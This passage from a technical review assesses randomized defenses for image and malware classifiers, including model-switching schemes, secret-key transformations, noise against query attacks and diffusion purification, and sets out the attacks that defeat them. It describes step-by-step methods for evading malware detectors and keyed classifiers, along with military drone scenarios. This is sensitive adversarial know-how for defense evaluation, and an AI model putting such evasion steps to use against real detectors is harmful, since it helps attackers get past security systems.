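The assumed attacker has the factory model and the training data and knows the procedure, but not the random numbers. But in the 2019 tests, the attacker used only the factory model. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled that model every time, but its examples fooled a newly trained network only 6.7 percent of the time on digits, 7.2 percent on German road signs and 17.3 percent on CIFAR-10. With 20 forks, the vote was correct for up to 98 percent of the adversarial examples. On road signs, having a person check the flagged images raised this to nearly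 100 percent, but the system also flagged 4 percent of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the strictest setting flagged more than 20 percent of clean images.

The low transfer rates partly reflect the choice of attack, since Carlini-Wagner examples only just cross the factory model's decision boundary. When the researchers allowed larger changes on CIFAR-10, more examples transferred.

Two years later the same team ran an adaptive attack. Song, Yan and Tan (2021), in *DeepMTD*, gave the attacker the same recipe as the device. The attacker made 20 forks of their own and looked for a small change that would fool most of them, by minimizing

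$$D(x,x')+c\sum_{k=1}^{20}L_k(x')$$

Here *D* measures the size of the change, *Lₖ* falls as fork *k* moves toward the attacker's chosen answer, and *c* balances the two. The examples fooled a new model, which the attacker had never seen, 38 percent of the time on digits, 51 percent on road signs and 52 percent on CIFAR-10. On road signs they fooled the attacker's own forks 52 percent of the time, so keeping the real forks secret made almost no difference.

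At a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent, the share of road-sign attacks that the defense stopped fell from 98.9 to 72 percent. Training each new network from scratch instead of from the factory weights raised that share back to 99 percent, with 4 percent false alarms, but it can take up to four times as long.

Even this attack could have been stronger. It aimed to fool only a majority of forks, but the detector at its strictest setting raises an alarm if any fork disagrees. In three examples from the paper, only 55 to 65 percent of the forks gave the wrong answer. An attacker who continued until all the forks gave the same wrong answer would win the vote and avoid the alarm. The percentages are also fairly rough, because the team used 100 clean images per dataset.

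An attacker with only the training data, and no forks, trained one surrogate and used it to compute a universal perturbation for road signs. The perturbation fooled the original model on 38 percent of images and a new one on 37 percent, so replacing the model gave no protection against this attack. The forks' disagreement did help, stopping 84 percent of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

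A third design by this group, *Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022), produces new models much more quickly. It uses a trained generator network that turns random numbers into a classifier's weights in about 0.1 milliseconds, so a car or drone can use a new ensemble for every video frame. An attacker who stole the ensemble in use got past the defense 52 percent of the time when the false-alarm rate was 1.1 percent. An attacker with only the generator did much worse, and one with only the training data failed between 88 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the attack.

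Those results support replacing models frequently as a defense against an attacker who has stolen the current ones, but they don't test every attack available to someone with the generator. That attacker prepared examples on a surrogate ensemble, but could instead draw a new ensemble at every step and average the gradients. This would be EOT with whole networks as the random draws.

### Replacing a pool on a schedule

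Morphence replaces its models after a set number of queries. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, describe both the original design and an improved version. The original works like this:

1. The defender makes ten copies of a base model and adds different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Each copy is retrained on its own shifted or rotated version of the training images.
3. Some copies also get adversarial training: five of the ten for digits, and eight or nine for CIFAR-10.
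4. All ten classify each input, and the system returns the most confident answer.
5. After 1,000 queries, a pool prepared in advance takes over.

The newer version adds a detector that measures how unusual an image looks compared with the training data. Unusual images go to the adversarially trained models and the rest go to the ordinary ones. In both versions, the same image gets the same output until the pool changes.

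The attacker had full access to the base model but not to the pool. The exception was SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries, which ran against the deployed system. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, with nine adversarially trained models and the detector's stricter setting, was as follows:

| Attack | One ordinary model | One adversarially trained model | Original Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
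|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| PGD | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 52.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 44.7% |
| SPSA | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 75.1% |

Against PGD, the original version did no better than a single ordinary model. Nearly all the PGD images went to models without adversarial training, because those models were the most confident, even when wrong. The detector fixed this routing problem, but the attacks may have been easy to detect because the perturbation budget was 0.3, about ten times the 0.031 common in CIFAR-10 experiments.

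The comparison with adversarial training also favors Morphence, because the single models seem to have faced attacks made directly on them, while Morphence faced PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples transferred from its base model. An adaptive attacker would build a similar pool, attack all its members and include the detector's score in the loss. Amich and colleagues did not run that attack, so their figures mainly measure resistance to transferred examples.

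They tested directly whether replacing the pool stops old attacks. They made SPSA examples by querying the first pool and tried the successful ones on the next four pools. About 87 percent stopped working on digits, but only 21 percent did on CIFAR-10, so an attacker could reuse about four out of five there. Inside a single pool without adversarial training, examples from a one-step attack transferred between CIFAR-10 models 95 percent of the time, and retraining on different versions of the images lowered this only to 86 percent.

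The schedule also has to leave time to build the next pool. With *K* pools in reserve, *Q* queries per pool, *T_q* seconds per query and *Tₙ* seconds to make a new pool, the defender needs

$$K\,Q\,T_q>T_n$$

A camera system that classifies 30 images a second would make 1,000 queries in 33 seconds and use up five reserve pools in less than three minutes. The embedded board that needed 45 minutes for 20 small networks would need more than 20 minutes for ten. A camera system with such a board would have to keep each pool much longer or receive new pools from elsewhere.

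### A test for military systems

Martin and colleagues tested a moving-target defense for models that armed forces might deploy forward, such as face recognition and object detection. The defense used an ensemble of models meant to be diverse, applied random affine transformations (such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale) to each input, and randomized the output decision. The attacks were iterative and gradient-based, like PGD.

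The defense was ineffective against a white-box attacker, who could "completely circumvent" the randomized output with a deterministic surrogate. One way to build one is to copy the models, leave out the final random choice and average their scores. The attacker then has a fixed target with steady gradients, and an image that fools every model works whichever answer the real system selects.

The ensemble made this easier because its models were not diverse enough. A developer therefore has to measure how well attacks transfer between models, not just train several of them. EOT can also average over the random transformations. Martin's team then gave a black-box attacker an ensemble of surrogates instead of one, and concluded from this test that the defense depends on attacks failing to transfer.

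### Imitating a pool the attacker has never seen

An attacker who does not know the current models can still collect their outputs. Rashid and Such used this approach in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, a systematic study of four moving-target defenses: MTDeep, DeepMTD, Morphence and StratDef (which switches among different kinds of model). The detectors classify programs by features, such as the permissions they request, and the attacker changes features to make malware look harmless.

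Their transfer attack takes six steps:

1. Send sample programs to the detector and record its answers.
2. Train four different surrogates on those answers: a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network.
3. Make an adversarial example against one surrogate.
4. Undo any change that would stop the malware from working.
5. Keep the example only if it fools at least three of the four surrogates.
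6. Send it to the real detector.

The surrogates do not have to match the hidden models one by one, because an example that fools several very different models probably exploits a weakness that many models share, including those in the next pool. About 100 sample programs were often enough, even though the attacker did not know that the target was a moving-target defense.

Rashid and Such also tested a query attack, which adds features from harmless programs to the malware until the detector accepts it. Averaged over their tests, the attacks evaded the defenses at these rates:

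| Dataset | Transfer attack, average | Transfer attack, highest | Query attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 56% | 96.3% | 72% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 50.3% | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 12.9% | 42.3% | 69% |

The transfer figures count only examples that had already fooled the surrogates, so the share of all malware that got through was lower. The researchers also changed lists of features and did not rebuild working programs. On the Windows data, the attacker could add features but not remove them, which explains much of the lower transfer rate there. Morphence let through only about 1 percent of the transferred examples on that dataset, but the query attack evaded it too.

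For malware detection, the solution to MTDeep's game always used the same model. DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle, and its answers rarely changed during the tests. Against these two defenses and Morphence, an adversarial example that worked once worked in all 100 repeated attempts. StratDef did change its answers, and repeated attempts succeeded on average 95 percent of the time on DREBIN, 65 percent on AndroZoo and 53 percent on SLEIPNIR. It also resisted transfer attacks best, with an evasion rate below 1 percent on AndroZoo.

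Rashid and Such estimated Morphence's schedule by sending the same program 10,000 times and watching for changes in the answer. They found that the pool of models probably changed every 1,000 queries or sooner. Attacks beat most defenses with fewer than about 150 queries, so an attacker could finish long before the next change. Attacks on images may need many more queries than attacks on malware features, because each pixel changes only slightly. Rashid and Such recommend changing models based on time or at random, because a schedule based on queries lets the attacker influence when the change happens.

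### The best case for a moving target

The evidence most favors switching or regenerating models when the enemy has captured an old copy, can send few or no queries to the current system, and faces new models that share few weaknesses with the old one. A drone fleet could meet these conditions after the enemy recovers a crashed aircraft, if every aircraft carries different models. The digit and road-sign results show the possible benefit. About 7 percent of attacks on the factory model fooled a new one, and 87 percent of successful attacks on one Morphence digit pool failed on later pools.

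An enemy who recovers a drone may also get the training data and the program that makes new models. In DeepMTD, an attacker with both raised the transfer rate on road signs from 7 to 51 percent. Mixing model families may reduce transfer, and Rashid and Such found that defenses that mixed them seemed to perform better. Training new models from scratch also helps, but it needs data and computing time that a small device may not have.

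Frequent replacement also puts models into service that nobody has examined individually. Sardino's generator produced 100,000 road-sign networks, with clean accuracy ranging from 94.6 to 96.9 percent. Their robust accuracy may vary too, so a buyer has to consider re-testing after each model change.

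## Can a defense rely on keeping its randomness secret?

Keeping the randomness secret protects a model only if the attacker needs to know it. Attackers who targeted random resizing and cropping did not need to know the next draw, because one adversarial example worked on nearly every draw. A defender can also hide the model's weights, the design of the defense, or a key, which is a number chosen once before training that fixes how the system transforms every image. In published tests, attackers who had the weights could often do without the key, and attackers who could only send queries overcame much of the random noise by sending more queries.

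### What cryptography asks of a key

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century military cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, cite it as the basis for image classifiers with secret keys. The rule suits armed forces because they must expect to lose equipment and can issue a new key more easily than a new machine.

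A designer can follow the principle about where to put the secret and still have a weak secret. A good cipher has far too many keys to try, a nearly correct key reveals nothing about the message, and, as far as anyone knows, reading the message without the key is infeasible. Attacking a keyed classifier is easier because the attacker doesn't have to recover the key. Any method of finding a small change to the input that causes a mistake is enough.

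Garg and colleagues argued in 2020 that a classifier could, in theory, have adversarial examples that no attacker could find in a reasonable time. But *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) describes building such a classifier for images as still an open problem.

### Scrambled images

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, divided each image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and used a secret key to scramble the 48 color values in each block (three per pixel). One version shuffles the values, another inverts half of them (turning each value *v* into 255 − *v*), and a third replaces half of them using a table from the FFX encryption method. The classifier trains on scrambled images and works properly only with the right key.

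With FFX, the model had 92.3 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 91.5 percent under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The attacker had the weights and knew the method but had to use a different key. EOT, which averaged gradients over 30 keys, did no better, fooling the three versions on 1.6 to 5.2 percent of images. That result is weak evidence of robustness because the defender always uses the same key, so there are no random draws to average over. The classifier was not trained on images transformed with the other keys, so gradients from those keys are of little use.

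AprilPyone and Kiya also tried to find the key by starting with a random one and swapping pairs of entries, keeping a swap whenever it raised the stolen model's accuracy on 128 images. The inverting version has about 32 trillion possible keys, but after the search had tried at most 11,280 swaps, the attack succeeded on 77.8 percent of images. The search could approach the real key step by step because a partly correct key still let the model classify some images correctly. The search failed against shuffling and FFX, where the attack succeeded on fewer than 4 percent of images.

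Rusu's team at DeepMind found a way around the key, which they call parametric bypass approximation. The attacker has the classifier's weights and training data, and proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the stolen classifier *f*.
2. Put a new, trainable network *h* in front of it, in place of the secret transformation.
3. Train only *h*, until the two networks together classify ordinary images correctly.
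4. Run PGD on the pair and send the resulting images to the real system.

In a formula, the attacker looks for the weights *ψ* of the new network that minimize the usual classification loss:

$$\psi^*=\arg\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L\left(f(h_\psi(x)),y\right)\right]$$

The new network only has to give the classifier inputs it recognizes, which doesn't require reproducing the scrambling. Against block shuffling, which has about 10⁶¹ possible keys, this attack reduced accuracy from 97 percent to zero at a budget of 8/255. Rusu and colleagues did not report a test of the FFX version, but nothing in their method is specific to shuffling.

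They also proposed a keyed defense of their own, LINAC. For each image, it trains a small network to predict a pixel's color from its position, and passes the network's internal values to the classifier. The key is a 64-bit number that sets the small network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the pixels. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Source of the adversarial examples | Accuracy left |
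|---|---|
| No attack | 93.1% |
| An ordinary model | 81.9% |
| Ten LINAC models with other keys | 75.6% |
| Ten altered LINAC models that rebuild the image, attacked with BPDA | 51.2% |
| One adversarially trained model | 39.2% |
| All 23 of the models used as sources | 37.0% |
| Parametric bypass approximation | 35.3% |

The key did hinder some attacks. Across 100,000 guessed keys, the classifier's accuracy averaged about 30 percent and never exceeded 57 percent, and examples made with other keys transferred poorly. But examples made on an adversarially trained model with no key fooled LINAC on most images. The 35.3 percent is also an upper limit. The adversarially trained model that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018 kept 47 percent accuracy at nearly the same budget without any secret. Rusu and colleagues say that LINAC hinders attacks but do not claim that the classifier is robust.

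How well attacks transfer between keys varies greatly. AprilPyone and Kiya trained a substitute model on CIFAR-10 with a different key, and its adversarial examples fooled the shuffling version of the defense only 5 percent of the time. On ImageNet, MaungMaung and colleagues list 67 percent accuracy for the earlier keyed defense in its original test, but only 10 percent when the attacker trains a model with a guessed key.

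Their own defense uses several keys, an approach related to randomized diversification. They started with a public, pre-trained network and retrained only its first layer and final classifier, once for each of five keys. The system draws one key for each query. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.2 to 71.6 percent. The defended model's accuracy was 64.7 percent against examples made on the public network and 70.1 percent against an attacker who retrained that network with guessed keys. As in the tests of activation pruning, the better-informed attacker did less damage, which suggests that their attack was weak.

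MaungMaung and colleagues then ran an EOT attack on imitation systems with one, three and five keys. Its success rate rose from 8.5 to 10.9 to 14.8 percent, and they did not test more than five keys. The attack used AutoAttack's random mode, which had missed nearly all the weakness in the random defense Sitawarin and colleagues tested. The assumed attacker also lacked the retrained layers, so the results do not apply to a stolen model.

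### A hidden design

In *Blind Pre-Processing*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2018) tried to hide the transformation itself. Their system smooths the image, adjusts its range, rounds the values to 15 levels and applies thermometer encoding. They proposed building these steps into a chip that works only with a key and whose circuits look the same whatever they compute. On handwritten digits, the preprocessing raised accuracy under attack from zero to 98.3 percent without adversarial training. They suggested autonomous vehicles as one use.

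BPDA had already defeated thermometer encoding, so the protection depends on the attacker being unable to imitate the hidden steps. Rakin and colleagues let their attacker see the training data before and after those steps, and an attacker could use these pairs to train a network to imitate the transformation. Rakin and colleagues considered this close to impossible because the chip would have about 9 × 10⁷⁷ possible keys, but learning a function from examples does not require its key. They also proposed requiring future attackers to succeed without approximating the hidden layer's gradient, but no enemy would follow that rule.

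### Noise against attackers who can only send queries

An attacker without the weights can still estimate a gradient by comparing the scores for an image *x* and a slightly changed copy:

$$g=\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

Here *f* is the correct class's lead over the others, *u* is a random direction and *μ* is the size of the change. Other attacks, such as Square Attack, keep any change that lowers the lead, without using a gradient.

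Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, added fresh Gaussian noise of size *ν* to every incoming image. The attacker then compares two scores that also differ because of the noise. If the model is roughly linear near the image, the useful difference grows with *μ* and the noise with √2 *ν*. Averaging *M* repeated queries divides the noise by √*M*, so the two become equal when

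$$M=2\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}\right)^2$$

With *ν* at 0.02 and *μ* at 0.001, as in the gradient-estimation tests below, that takes 800 repetitions. Qin and colleagues tried up to ten in those tests. The following table gives the attacks' success rates with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, and the average number of queries in successful attacks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no averaging | CIFAR-10, 10 repetitions | ImageNet, no averaging | ImageNet, 10 repetitions |
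|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 69.9% (380) | 87.9% (223) | 64.7% (93) | 82.9% (328) |
| SignHunter | 63.3% (459) | 80.9% (759) | 46.8% (173) | 56.9% (659) |
| NES | 51.6% (1,448) | 55.7% (3,246) | 23.8% (2,533) | 21.9% (5,658) |
| ECO | 28.0% (904) | 20.7% (2,560) | 33.4% (1,237) | 30.8% (3,091) |

Averaging helped the first two attacks considerably, but it hurt ECO, and NES on ImageNet, because repeating each query ten times left a tenth as many steps. When NES could send ten times as many queries in total, its success rate on ImageNet rose to 30.9 percent.

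Increasing *μ* can take fewer queries than adding repetitions. When Qin and colleagues tuned both for each attack, NES succeeded on 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 75.5 percent of ImageNet images at the same noise level, though on different networks. They also derived an upper bound on the attacker's error that stays above zero however many queries the attacker averages, and concluded that averaging has limited value. But an upper bound cannot show that an attack must fail, because the actual error may be smaller.

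Adding the noise to adversarial training did reduce the success rate of the tuned Square Attack on CIFAR-10, from 50 to 27 percent, but clean accuracy fell from 89.5 to 87.4 percent.

Averaging over repeated queries also weakens defenses that add noise elsewhere. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) adds noise to the scores and acknowledges that enough repeated queries would average it out. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds it inside the network and reports that averaging weakens random defenses even when the total number of queries stays the same. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) stresses that averaging requires extra queries, which a defender can hope to benefit from.

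Returning only a label does not solve the problem either. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only labels, searches for the boundary between two classes and moves along it. One wrong answer can send the search to the wrong place. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, randomly changed 5 percent of the answers from a digit classifier, and the typical image change HopSkipJump needed grew from 0.006 to 0.022. Their own attack estimates how noisy the answers are near each point and repeats queries only as often as necessary. It still needed a typical change of only 0.006, with about 35 percent more queries than HopSkipJump. They found that existing random defenses offered "almost no extra robustness" against it.

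### Random logit scaling

The defense in *Random Logit Scaling*, which multiplies the raw scores by a random factor *m*, changes only how confident the model appears. If *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the probabilities of two classes, the attacker sees

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

A change that lowers the correct class's lead may therefore seem to raise it. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, the success rate of Square Attack on one CIFAR-10 network fell from 100 to 43 percent, and that of SignHunter fell from 100 to 18 percent. Successful Square attacks took 92 queries on average. These tests all used a perturbation budget of 0.05, and doubling it raised Square Attack's success rate to 85 percent.

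They then let Square Attack average repeated queries:

| Repetitions | Factors from 0.5 to 10 | Factors from 0.5 to 1,000 | Average queries, wider range | Input noise of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% | 10 | 57.0% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 41.2% | 101 | 67.2% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% | 362 | 74.2% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% | 889 | 94.9% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 70.1% | 1,176 | 91.4% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% | 2,041 | 84.9% |

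Against the wider range, the attack succeeded 42.5 percent of the time with ten repetitions and 75.7 percent with 25, so a test that stopped at ten would have understated the threat. With 25 repetitions, successful attacks still took fewer than 900 queries on average. Scaling remained better than input noise, but it only forces a determined attacker to make hundreds of queries.

Averaging is also the only adaptive attack that the researchers tried on their defense, and it may not be the best one. The same factor multiplies every score in an answer, so it cancels out of a ratio. If *z_y* is the correct class's raw score, and *z_a* and *z_b* are those of the second and third classes, then

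$$\frac{m z_y-m z_a}{m z_y-m z_b}=\frac{z_y-z_a}{z_y-z_b}$$

An attacker who lowers this ratio is working with the true scores and needs no repetitions. Under the defense's stated threat model, the attacker sees the scaled raw scores, which are enough to compute the ratio. Returning rounded probabilities instead would make the attack harder, because a large scaling factor pushes the top probability so close to 1 that rounding may erase the others. The researchers acknowledge that scaling doesn't affect label-only attacks. Those attacks usually need more queries, however.

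Defenses that return misleading scores without using randomness have similar problems. AAA, for example, alters the scores so that an attacker often moves in the wrong direction. The same researchers made Square Attack reverse direction after every ten failed steps, and its success rate rose from 46 to 81 percent, with an average of 2,946 queries.

### Tampering with the random numbers

An enemy may also interfere with the source of the randomness. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) studied this in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, using randomized smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and calculates a radius around the image within which no adversarial example should exist. The calculation assumes that the noise is Gaussian. In their example, an analyst uses the method to confirm that a satellite image shows an enemy tank. An attacker who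 controls the noise can make a doubtful detection look certain or a sound one look doubtful.

The researchers altered PCG64, the default random number generator in the Python library NumPy. Software turns each 64-bit number from the generator into one noise value, and a single bit decides whether that value is positive or negative. The mildest alterations changed only some of the numbers. They compared the calculated radius with the correct one for 500 CIFAR-10 images:

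| Alteration | Images with the radius overstated by more than half | Largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Make all noise positive | 28% | 81-fold |
| Make some negative noise positive | 9% | 18-fold |
| Move some noise toward zero | 7% | 6-fold |

The standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, missed the two milder alterations in short samples. Three of the tests can run on samples as short as 100 bits, but the pass rate dropped clearly only above 100,000 bits. At a million bits, these tests detected both alterations. About 300 of 1,000 samples passed the simplest test, which counts ones and zeros, compared with the 980 expected from a sound generator.

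Dahiya and colleagues also tested whether 5,000 of the resulting noise values followed a normal distribution. The test detected the noise with too many positive values but missed the noise that had been moved toward zero. They recommend testing both the raw bits and the finished noise, using several tests and about 100,000 samples. The full NIST suite takes hours, so a system cannot run it continuously, and a generator that passes before delivery could still change later.

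Tampering of this kind has a precedent. The US National Security Agency promoted a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which became a standard and the default in a widely used encryption library from the company RSA. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 confirmed a covert program to weaken encryption standards.

### Capture, insiders and suppliers

A drone that classifies images without a radio link must carry its model's weights and, if it uses a keyed transformation, the key or an equivalent. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) recommends keeping the key on a secure server, which such a drone cannot reach.

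A tamper-resistant chip might stop the enemy from reading the key, but the captured drone would still classify whatever the enemy showed it. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key, and a working captured unit breaks that assumption. The enemy can also query such a unit without limit, so noise that adds a few thousand queries to an attack gives little protection.

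After a capture, the defender has to replace the key in every unit that shares it. With the block-wise defenses, that means retraining the classifier. The version by MaungMaung and colleagues needs less retraining, because each new key takes one pass through the training data and changes only two parts of the network. Giving each unit its own key would keep one captured unit from exposing the others' keys, but adversarial examples made on that unit might still work on the others.

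The next draw is easier to protect, provided the system collects fresh physical randomness. If it runs on a stored seed, anyone who copies the generator's internal state can compute every later draw. Predicting the draw matters most against a randomized ensemble in which no single change to the input fools all the models. With two equally likely models and a different successful attack on each, an attacker who can predict the draw succeeds every time instead of half the time. Even without the seed, an attacker who captures a unit can learn the distribution of draws, which is all that EOT requires.

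Developers, maintenance staff and suppliers may know the design from the start, and the defender cannot replace a design as quickly as a key. A person who trains the model may also have the weights and the key. A supplier of only the random number generator can do damage without knowing any of these secrets, as with the altered version of PCG64.

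## Does cleaning inputs with a random generative model hold up?

Unlike random transformations, which leave the classifier with a damaged image, purification tries to repair the image first. The defender adds noise to the input, then uses a generative model trained to produce realistic images to remove the noise and the attacker's change. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. DiffPure, the best-known version, had a reported robust accuracy of 71 percent on CIFAR-10 in 2022. Better attacks have since lowered that to between 42 and 47 percent, less than good adversarial training achieves.

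### Two ways to clean an image

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, built a purifier from an energy-based model, a network that gives every image a number called its energy. Realistic images have low energy and unrealistic ones have high energy. The defense works as follows:

1. Move the input image a small step toward lower energy and add a little random noise.
2. Repeat this 1,500 times.
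3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.
4. Do the same for about 150 copies of the input, each with different noise, and average the scores.

In a formula, each small step is

$$X_{k+1}=X_k-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k)+\tau Z_k$$

where *U* is the energy, *τ* sets the step size and *Zₖ* is fresh Gaussian noise. Over many steps the image loses the small details of its starting point, including the attacker's change, but it usually keeps its class for much longer. With 100 steps or fewer, the defense had almost no robustness. With 1,500, it had 84.1 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54.9 percent under an attack that combined BPDA and EOT at a budget of 8/255. Without purification, PGD reduced the same classifier's accuracy to zero.

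DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, uses a diffusion model instead. This is the kind of network behind many image generators, and it learns to predict the noise in a noisy picture. DiffPure has three steps:

1. Mix the input image with Gaussian noise.
2. Remove a small part of the predicted noise and add a little fresh noise. Repeat this about 100 times, until the image should be clean.
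3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

The mixing step is

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

where *ε* is the noise and *α* determines how much of the image remains. Too little noise leaves the attacker's change in place, and too much destroys the object itself. For CIFAR-10, *α* is about 0.90, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.32 on the model's scale from −1 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale, so the noise in a typical pixel is five times as large as the attacker's change.

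Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, but not that they become close enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. An attacker can coordinate changes to all of them, but the noise in each value is independent. If every value changes by the full budget, the whole pattern is about ten times as large as the typical noise in the same direction. The noise therefore hides the change in any one pixel, but a network that responds to the whole pattern can still detect it.

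### Why early attacks were too weak

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack, averaging over 20 draws, and measured 70.6 percent accuracy. The best network of the same size that was adversarially trained without extra data kept 65.2 percent. However, the attack on DiffPure used an approximate gradient.

Computing an exact gradient normally requires storing every intermediate value from about 100 runs of a large network. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of memory. The full chain also has thousands of layers, and a gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control as it passes through them. Randomness adds more work because the attack has to purify each image several times per step. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step purifies each image 4,000 times,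 which takes about 400,000 runs of the diffusion network.

BPDA avoids this work by treating the purifier as if it did nothing, which is a poor approximation for a diffusion model. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a diffusion purifier changes a clean image considerably, whereas blurring and JPEG compression leave it nearly unchanged. DiffPure kept 81.4 percent accuracy against BPDA with EOT.

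For AutoAttack, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward from the purified image to the input. It recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how well the computer solves the equation.

Lee and Kim attacked the full-length purifier using gradients from a shorter purification process, whose fewer, larger steps let the gradient fit in memory. PGD with 20 draws left 74.4 percent accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.8 percent with gradients from the shorter process. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with the same gradients, leaving 63.6 percent. The accuracy of GDMP, a related defense that keeps the purified image similar to the input, fell from 75.6 percent under BPDA to 24.1 percent. Without that guidance its accuracy was higher, at 38.4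 percent, probably because staying close to the input also preserves the attacker's change.

Kang, Song and Li (2023) added a second loss in *DiffAttack* to try to keep the gradient useful. Their attack compares the image at several points during cleaning with the noisy image from the matching point while noise was being added, and pushes the two apart. They reported 46.9 percent accuracy for DiffPure under this attack. Accuracy for a purifier based on DDPM, a diffusion model that works in separate steps instead of continuous time, fell from 75.0 percent under BPDA to 54.7 percent under DiffAttack.

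The number of draws also has a large effect when the attack is short. With 20 PGD steps, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured 69.0 percent accuracy with one draw per step and 56.0 percent with ten. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) computed full gradients and measured 45.8 percent accuracy with 200 steps and 20 draws. Accuracy was 45.6 percent with twice the draws and 46.2 percent with twice the steps, so more steps or draws would probably not have strengthened the attack.

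### What the randomness contributes

Nie and colleagues also tested a version of DiffPure that added random noise at the start but none during cleaning. Its accuracy under attack was 39.9 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for the fully random version, suggesting that the extra randomness added 31 percentage points. When Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with full gradients, the figures were 41.2 and 45.8 percent respectively, so most of the apparent benefit came from the weakness of the earlier attack. Liu and colleagues attribute DiffPure's robustness more to randomness than to cleaning, because the defense loses most of its robustness if the attacker knows all the noise in advance.

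The long chain of steps also adds little. When Li and colleagues cut a cleaning process with no added noise from 100 steps to one, accuracy under attack stayed at 41.4 percent and clean accuracy fell only from 93.5 to 91.8 percent. A one-step purifier is far easier to test, because the whole gradient fits in memory. It is also much faster, which matters because Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use.

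### Attacks with full gradients

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in earlier programs meant to compute exact gradients. In one case, rounding made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purification itself. They corrected these errors and averaged over as many as 128 draws. They also argue that, because the purifier is itself a neural network, an attacker with good gradients can make it produce an image of the wrong class, rather than only finding a change that survives purification.

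Kassis and colleagues report accuracy below 17.2 percent, but they count an image as lost if any one of several purifications leads to a mistake. *Keep It Real* (2025) gives a similar worst-case estimate of 14.1 percent for a purifier shortened to nine steps. A majority vote over several purifications restored some of the lost robustness, but Kassis and colleagues then reduced it to about zero with smooth changes spread over neighboring pixels, which are harder for a purifier to remove. That attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes, so its result is not directly comparable with those for a per-pixel budget of 8/255.

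Researchers disagree about whether EOT is the right attack against purification. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that gradients from different purifications conflict, so averaging them weakens the attack. Their method concentrates on the vulnerable purifications instead. A similar conflict made EOT fail against randomized ensembles. But Kassis and colleagues found that specialized attacks of this kind did worse than a standard attack once the gradients were computed correctly.

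The most detailed recent test comes from Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Hill had helped develop the energy-based purifier. MEFA computes the full gradient in four steps:

1. Purify the image once, and save the image and the random noise at every step, but none of the network's internal values.
2. Go to the last step, reload its saved image and noise, and run that step again with the internal values in memory.
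3. Compute the gradient of that one step, combine it with the gradient from the steps after it, and clear the memory.
4. Move back one step and repeat until reaching the input.

If *D* is one cleaning step, *xₜ* the image before it and *zₜ* its noise, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial D(x_t,z_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

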